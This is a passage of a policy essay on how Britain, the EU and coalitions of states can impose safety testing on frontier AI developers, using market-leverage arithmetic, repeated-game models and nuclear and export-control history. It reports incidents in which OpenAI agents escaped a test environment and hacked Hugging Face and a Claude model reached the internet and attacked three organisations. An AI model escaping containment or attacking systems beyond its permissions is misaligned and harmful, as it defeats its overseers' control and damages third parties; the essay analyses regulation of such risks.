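If that happened, the AI Security Institute could still test closed models after their public release, with the safeguards on. It could also download open-weight models without anyone's permission. It found two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to be about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Testing open models would therefore give Britain a fair idea of what the best closed models could do some months earlier, but it wouldn't help anyone fix a new closed model before launch.

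Britain can also regulate companies within its borders. According to Butcher, Narayan planned to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. Such rules could reveal harm from a foreign model without the developer's help, but only after it had happened.

Parliament could go further and make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. The White House could still delay the tests, but the developer couldn't launch in Britain in the meantime. But British companies would have to wait for the model too, including those that wanted to use it to repair their software.

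### What can the EU demand?

The EU's AI Act covers any developer, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the European market. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

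Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

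Developers don't need the EU's approval before they sell a model. They do most of the testing themselves, and the European Commission can check their work. A European official may therefore see a dangerous model later than a British tester does, even though the official has much more power to act.

### The first investigations

The first serious use of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. A Claude model reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations.

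Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

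Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the escaped agents had hit any EU-based organisations.

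#### Does the law cover a model that isn't on sale yet?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both escapes happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

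Both sides have reasonable arguments. The Act expects developers of the most powerful models to assess risks throughout a model's life, which would mean little if everything before the launch were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in "real-world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a product outside the laboratory, and it fits an accidental escape poorly. The lawyers' argument is strongest for models that weren't yet on sale, since the exemption ends once a model reaches the market.

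If the lawyers are right, the Commission could supervise the models that Europeans buy but have little say over stronger ones that developers use only internally. An internal model can still escape and attack a European company. Blocking European sales is a poor way to control a model that the developer isn't trying to sell, unless the Commission can respond by holding back the developer's other products.

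### Would a developer leave Europe?

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply but that "if we can't, we'll cease operating". Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days after his London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

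OpenAI also lobbied more quietly. That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had urged officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as automatically "high-risk", a category with heavy obligations. The final law didn't treat them that way. Other companies and some governments also wanted lighter rules, so it's hard to say how much OpenAI's lobbying mattered, or whether its threat to leave made any difference.

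Companies have been more willing to hold back individual products:

| Product | Main legal concern | What happened in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot (2023) | Privacy | Arrived about two months late, after talks with the Irish regulator |
| Meta's Threads (2023) | Rules for large platforms | Arrived about five months late |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones (2024) | Competition | Arrived about five months late |
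| Meta's Llama models that can read images (2024) | Privacy | Meta's licence excluded European companies, and did so again for Llama 4 in 2025 |

None of these disputes was about safety testing, but they suggest that a developer is more likely to delay a product in Europe than to abandon the market.

#### When is the threat believable?

Suppose a developer has €20 billion in yearly revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, and keeps half of its revenue after paying to run its models. It then earns €2 billion a year in the EU, so a threat to leave over tests that cost €100 million isn't believable. If the Commission would close the market to a developer that refused its conditions, those conditions could cost the developer up to €2 billion a year. If the Commission would only impose a yearly fine of €600 million, that would be the limit, because the developer would rather pay the fine than accept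 a costlier condition.

Delays are different because a developer can delay a model in one place and sell it everywhere else. Suppose each month of delay costs a twentieth of a year's earnings in the markets affected. A five-month delay worldwide would cost this developer €2.5 billion, so it would rather leave Europe. Delaying only the European launch would cost €500 million, so the developer would almost certainly do that, and European defenders would get the model months after everyone else.

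A company loses less revenue by withholding a model if it has other businesses. In 2024 Meta earned about 23 per cent of its revenue in Europe, mostly from advertising, and it could keep image-reading Llama models from European companies while still selling adverts there. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell their models, so withdrawing them from Europe would end nearly all their business there.

The Commission's threats also have to be believable, and a fine or a restriction on one model is easier to believe than a complete ban on Anthropic. A ban would take Anthropic's models away from many of the customers that the June export order had cut off, and the Commission has itself been asking for access to powerful American models. But on the numbers above, the EU would lose more than two-thirds of its leverage if it relied on fines alone.

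Competition between sellers can help a government insist on safety tests. In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a proposed law making platforms pay news publishers. Microsoft then said it would stay and was ready to improve its own search engine, Bing, for Australians. Google stayed and signed deals with publishers, although the government also softened the law. Europe would be in a similar position if one frontier developer refused its tests and two others with comparable models accepted them.

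A company may still carry out its threat to withdraw a product if the product earns it little. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014 over a compulsory payment to publishers, and brought it back in 2022 after Spain changed the law. It kept its search engine there throughout.

### Can one market's rules change a model everywhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules can spread without other governments adopting them, as with Apple's USB-C chargers. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that this applies to AI. Their doubts are reasonable for features that a company can switch off in one region, but seem less convincing for safety tests.

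A developer usually trains one model and serves it around the world. If a test done for the EU finds that the model helps people make biological weapons, that finding also applies to the model Americans use. Similarly, better protection of the weights against theft applies wherever the customers are. Developers can much more easily confine limits on use or changes to launch timing to Europe. So Europe has a better chance of influencing how developers test and guard their models than how they sell them elsewhere.

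ChatGPT's suspension in Italy is a small example of both outcomes. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with age checks for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. In the same week, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI may have planned that setting anyway, but Italy obtained the other changes even though the company could have stayed out of the country.

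The EU has also drawn up a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models should bring in outside evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signing was probably easier for companies that already did much of this work, so the signatures are weak evidence that the EU changed their behaviour.

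#### What if Washington objects?

A developer can normally satisfy both the EU and the United States by following the stricter rule, but not if one government demands something the other forbids. For example, the Commission could ask to examine a model's source code while the American government required an export licence to hand it over. An American developer would probably obey Washington, as Anthropic did in June.

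Washington can also pressure the EU directly. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The threat was not specifically about safety tests, but Europe imports its AI chips, so a similar threat over the AI Act would be serious. The Commission would have to weigh fining one developer against the risk of less computing power for every European company that needs American chips.

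The EU still has one important advantage over Britain, which is its law on models sold in Europe. If Washington tells a developer not to share an unreleased model, British testers don't get it. The Commission may have to wait too, but the developer has to comply with European law once it wants to sell the model there. To prevent that, Washington would have to stop the sale, at a cost to an American company, or persuade the EU not to enforce its rules.

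## Can states keep their leverage by setting conditions together?

If every state that could host a developer demands the same safety conditions, the developer can't escape them by moving. In the earlier example, state A's deal was worth 10 to a developer and state B's was worth 8. B's own conditions cost 1, so A could impose conditions costing at most 3. Suppose both states now impose a condition costing 6. The developer gets 4 from A and only 2 from B, so it accepts the condition and stays with A. The common condition could cost up to 10 before the developer turned both states down.

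B has a reason to break the agreement, though. It can win the developer by cutting the cost of its condition to just under 4. Its government may even consider this responsible, since the condition would still be much stricter than the one it imposed before the agreement. A would then have to weaken its own condition, and the agreement would collapse.

An agreement doesn't need to include every country. If state C stays outside and its deal is worth only 2 to the developer, A can still impose conditions costing 8. An agreement between just the United States and China would cover most of the computing power a developer could get anywhere.

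In the 1996 auction model, agreements between rival buyers are unlikely to work, but the model covers only a single sale. Governments deal with developers year after year, so they can punish a state that undercuts the others.

### How long can a state cheat?

Suppose each state gets 3 in every period while both hold firm. A state that undercuts gets 5 in each period until the other notices. The agreement then breaks down for good, and each state gets 1 per period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with this one. If the other state notices after one period, holding firm pays when

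3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

If detection takes two periods, the cheating state collects 5 twice. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ², and the threshold for δ rises to about 0.71. For a state with δ = 0.6, holding firm is worth 7.5 in total. Undercutting is worth 6.5 if it is detected after one period, but 8.9 if it is detected after two.

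| Periods before detection | Weight on the next period needed to hold firm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect if states are patient. If the other state has the same chance of noticing a breach in every period, a state does better by holding firm when that chance is at least (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is its discount factor. For a state with δ = 0.9, a chance of about 11 per cent per period is enough.

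AI may make states less patient, however. Suppose a government with δ = 0.9 sees a 40 per cent chance that somebody will gain a decisive lead before the next period, and that the agreement won't matter once that happens. The weight it gives to the next period then falls to 0.54. It would keep to the agreement if the other state could detect cheating within one period, but not if detection took two. A lead in AI may also last only months, so an inspection that finds cheating after a year might come too late to undo much of the advantage.

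The threat to abandon the agreement forever may also be hard to believe, because the state that carries it out loses 2 per period too. If the states go back to cooperating after one bad period, a state that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 later, which any impatient state would accept. Two bad periods deter cheating only if δ is at least about 0.62.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Countries that sell nuclear technology have long tried to set common conditions. They compete to supply a recipient state, whereas the states in the example above compete for one developer, but both groups face a similar temptation to offer looser conditions than their rivals.

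India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, using technology from Canada and the United States. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, then brought the main suppliers together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (Stewart 2025, *Finally a functional regime*). Its founders included the Soviet Union as well as the United States and its allies (National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*), so rivals could evidently agree that they didn't want more countries to have the bomb.

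The group agreed to sell listed equipment only if the buyer accepted international inspections of it. Several members wanted to require buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, but France refused. It hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and thought export rules tied to the treaty were discriminatory. It was willing to harmonise rules mainly so that no supplier could win business by being laxer than the others.

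The full group didn't meet between September 1977 and March 1991. Meanwhile, Pakistan was buying parts that had ordinary industrial uses and weren't on the list. Britain had learned by 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices that can drive the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Without a working forum, Britain had to approach other supplier governments one by one, and the controls they adopted were slow and patchy. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. It already had the designs and European contacts, so faster coordination might not have stopped it, but would probably have made the parts harder to get.

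In 1992 the group finally adopted the stricter condition for significant new exports. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme had alarmed the members, and France was joining the treaty. Most members had already adopted some version of the condition on their own, so they gave up little by applying it jointly.

The 2008 exception for India openly weakened this condition. India had nuclear weapons and hadn't signed the treaty, but the United States wanted to allow civilian nuclear trade with it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Public statement* (2008) records that the members approved the exception by consensus, based on an American draft. According to the Arms Control Association, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand apparently resisted longest, but they gave way after slight changes and an Indian statement that mostly repeated earlier promises.

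Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, called the decision a serious blow to efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Supporters could reply that India agreed to open more of its civilian reactors to inspectors. Arms Control Wonk's *India Gets NSG Waiver* (2008) expected French and Russian reactor companies to gain more from the decision than the American company Westinghouse.

Better monitoring couldn't have prevented the exception, because nobody was hiding anything. Any member could have blocked it, but a small country may be unwilling to veto what a powerful ally wants. An AI agreement would face the same problem if Washington or Beijing wanted an exception for a favoured partner.

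### COCOM and the Toshiba machines

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, limited Western sales of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It was a gentlemen's understanding rather than a treaty, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. Each member could veto another's exports of controlled goods. A shared enemy and most members' dependence on the United States for their defence probably did more to hold COCOM together than its rules.

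COCOM's most famous failure began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four huge milling machines for $17.4 million. The machines could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computer controls. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) recounts that both companies obtained government approval by describing the machines as a simpler model that COCOM allowed. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983 and disguised them as drilling equipment.

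The sales didn't become a public scandal until 1987, and accounts differ on who first discovered them. In one, an employee of a Japanese trading company reported the deal to COCOM after trying to blackmail his colleagues. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Enforcing an agreement on AI would require a more reliable way to detect violations.

Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Of the governments involved, only West Germany's had cooperated with the investigation. If a period in the repeated game is a year, a ten-year detection lag raises the threshold to 0.93.

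The allies stayed in COCOM, whereas the states in the game would have abandoned it. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, several times what the company had charged for the machines. Japan also promised tougher penalties and an increase in its export control staff from 40 to 80 (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The White House opposed bills in Congress to punish the two companies, arguing that the real fault was weak national controls (Reagan Library, 1987).

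The damage from the sale is hard to measure. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials later disagreed about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

In this case companies deceived their own governments, so a state can act in good faith and still fail to deliver what it promised. An AI agreement that relied on developers' descriptions of their models would have the same weakness. To avoid it, inspectors would need to test the models or check the chips directly.

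In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) also conclude from COCOM that the list of controlled goods tends to grow, which makes it harder to enforce and gives members more reason to defect. A short list of serious AI conditions may therefore last longer than an ambitious one.

### The arms transfer talks of 1977–78

President Jimmy Carter wanted to reduce the world's arms trade and announced limits on American sales in May 1977, but he needed other suppliers to join him. France, Britain and West Germany said they would wait for the Soviet Union to show restraint. They may have doubted that they would ever have to follow through. French and British arms makers depended on exports far more than American ones did.

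The United States and the Soviet Union, which together made more than two-thirds of arms sales to the developing world, held four rounds of talks between December 1977 and December 1978. By the third round they had agreed to discuss both the principles for choosing recipients and technical limits on weapons. They also planned to choose regions to start with.

The talks broke down over which regions to discuss. Washington proposed Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The Soviets proposed East Asia and West Asia, which Washington took to mean China, South Korea and Iran. The Carter administration was about to normalize relations with China and was worried about unrest in Iran, so it told its negotiators to refuse to discuss those regions.

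When the two leaders met in June 1979, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained that the Americans would discuss only regions that interested them. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Carter's reply that they should begin where neither side had long-standing commitments. This was a sensible way to get a first agreement, but it would have left out each side's most important customers, and the talks never resumed.

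Suppliers outside the talks had meanwhile increased their sales. American arms exports to developing countries fell from $5.4 billion in 1977 to $3.6 billion in 1981, while French and British exports to them rose by a combined $2.1 billion. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but it made American restraint look pointless to Americans, and Washington dropped its ceiling on sales in 1980.

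Talks over AI could easily stall in the same way. Washington might want to limit Chinese open-weight models, while Beijing might want to discuss American chip controls. But the negotiators would have one advantage over Carter, because no other country can yet replace American and Chinese computing power the way France and Britain replaced American weapons.

### What could states require together?

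A shared licence would be the simplest arrangement. Governments would let a developer sell a frontier model in their markets only after the model passed the same tests, and they would accept each other's results. The EU can already restrict a model's sale, and one of the bills in Congress would require approval before release. Cheating would be fairly easy to notice, because a public launch is hard to hide. But the licence wouldn't cover models that a developer or an army used only internally, where a state would gain most by cheating.

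#### Chips in return for commitments

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that didn't comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. They would also track their own chips, perhaps with a registry, audits and location checks.

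This would make leaving the agreement less attractive. If a state that loses its chips gets 0 per period instead of 1, the threshold in the repeated game falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Members could offer access to frontier models on the same terms, and could withdraw it much faster than they could recover chips.

The threat would work best on countries that need foreign chips, such as the United Arab Emirates. It would have less effect on China, which is building its own chip industry, and almost none on the United States, which controls the supply. It would therefore be weakest against the two countries whose compliance with the agreement matters most.

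#### Verified limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition that would go much further, capping the total computation used to train a model and restricting research that could get around the cap. Members would locate existing chips with the help of intelligence agencies and police, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors continuing physical access. Inspectors would first check whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones.

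The case for counting chips is that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones, which are easier to find than software. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation, so the proposal also restricts research. Those restrictions would be much harder to check, because people can work on ideas without a data centre. The agreement would also delay useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to foreign inspectors. Whether it is worth these drawbacks depends largely on how likely one thinks a race to superintelligence is to end in disaster.

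#### Could anyone check?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Brundage, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If each of six independent methods had only a 2 per cent chance of catching a cheat in any period, together they would have an 11.4 per cent chance, just enough to deter a state with δ = 0.9. But a clever cheat might defeat several at once, and Brundage says the methods still need significant research before states could rely on them confidently.

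Some promises are much easier to verify than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would run only when a signed message confirmed that an approved classifier was checking the model's inputs and outputs. It estimates that this could be ready in one to four years. Countries could also agree to remove dangerous information from training data, which would be moderately easy to do but harder to prove.

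*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding features to data-centre chips that verify compliance but don't enforce the rules. A state that couldn't show it was complying would face retaliation, and the others would probably stop complying too. This is close to the repeated game, with the chips helping states notice cheating sooner.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares verification through human oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure. It finds that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing before the two governments could agree on practical arrangements.

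### Who is asking for an agreement?

In July 2026, employees of the leading American developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it within a day or so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask for a slowdown now, which probably made it easier to sign.

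The signatories' reasoning is much like the repeated game. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that no company or country can easily slow down alone, because its rivals might overtake it. To slow down together, each would need a way to check that the others were complying. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked other companies, Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. An accident like that can alarm states into cooperating, as the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme did for the suppliers group, but the alarm may fade before the verification tools are ready.

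The American and Chinese governments have started with something more modest. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported before the September round that the United States wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

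After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced plans for a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The channel doesn't require either country to test a model or restrain a developer. It could still be useful, because a government that can ask about a strange cyberattack is less likely to mistake an accident for an act of war. Regular contact would also give the two sides a forum for raising suspicions of cheating, which the nuclear suppliers lacked for more than thirteen years.

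### Would a cartel of governments be any better?

Developing countries saw the nuclear suppliers as a cartel of rich states working against them, and an AI agreement could deserve the same complaint. If the United States and China decided together who could have frontier models, a poorer country could no longer play one supplier off against the other. It might go without tools for medicine or cyber defence because of conditions it had no part in writing. The suppliers group considered inviting customer countries in 1975 but made no decision. Giving customer countries a vote on AI conditions would make the agreement fairer, though probably slower to negotiate.

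Common conditions could also protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. A set of tests costing $20 million would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 20 per cent from one that earns $100 million. Charging according to a company's size, or testing only the most capable models, would reduce this disadvantage. A cap on training is harder to make neutral, because it would tend to preserve existing leads.

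Governments might also use their joint leverage for something other than safety. An agreement that lets states impose conditions costing a developer 10 instead of 3 doesn't determine what those conditions are. Several governments could jointly demand help with domestic surveillance as easily as outside testing, and the developer would have no other government to turn to. People who thought Anthropic was right to refuse the Pentagon have good reason to worry about this.

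Finally, the common standard could be bad. Competition between jurisdictions can expose a bad rule, as Chinese drone sales did when American rules treated slow drones like missiles. If one country's testers find in ten days the same flaws that another's find in thirty, developers can point out that the extra delay achieves little. They could not make that comparison if all the countries shared one review.

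But competition exposes some mistakes much faster than others. A company notices the harm from a needless delay within weeks, while a missing safeguard may seem harmless for years and then contribute to a disaster. Governments could allow for this by agreeing on minimum conditions for dangers that cross borders, such as theft of model weights or help with biological weapons, and letting each country try its own methods above that minimum. They would still need to review the minimum regularly, since a test written for this year's models may reveal little about next year's.
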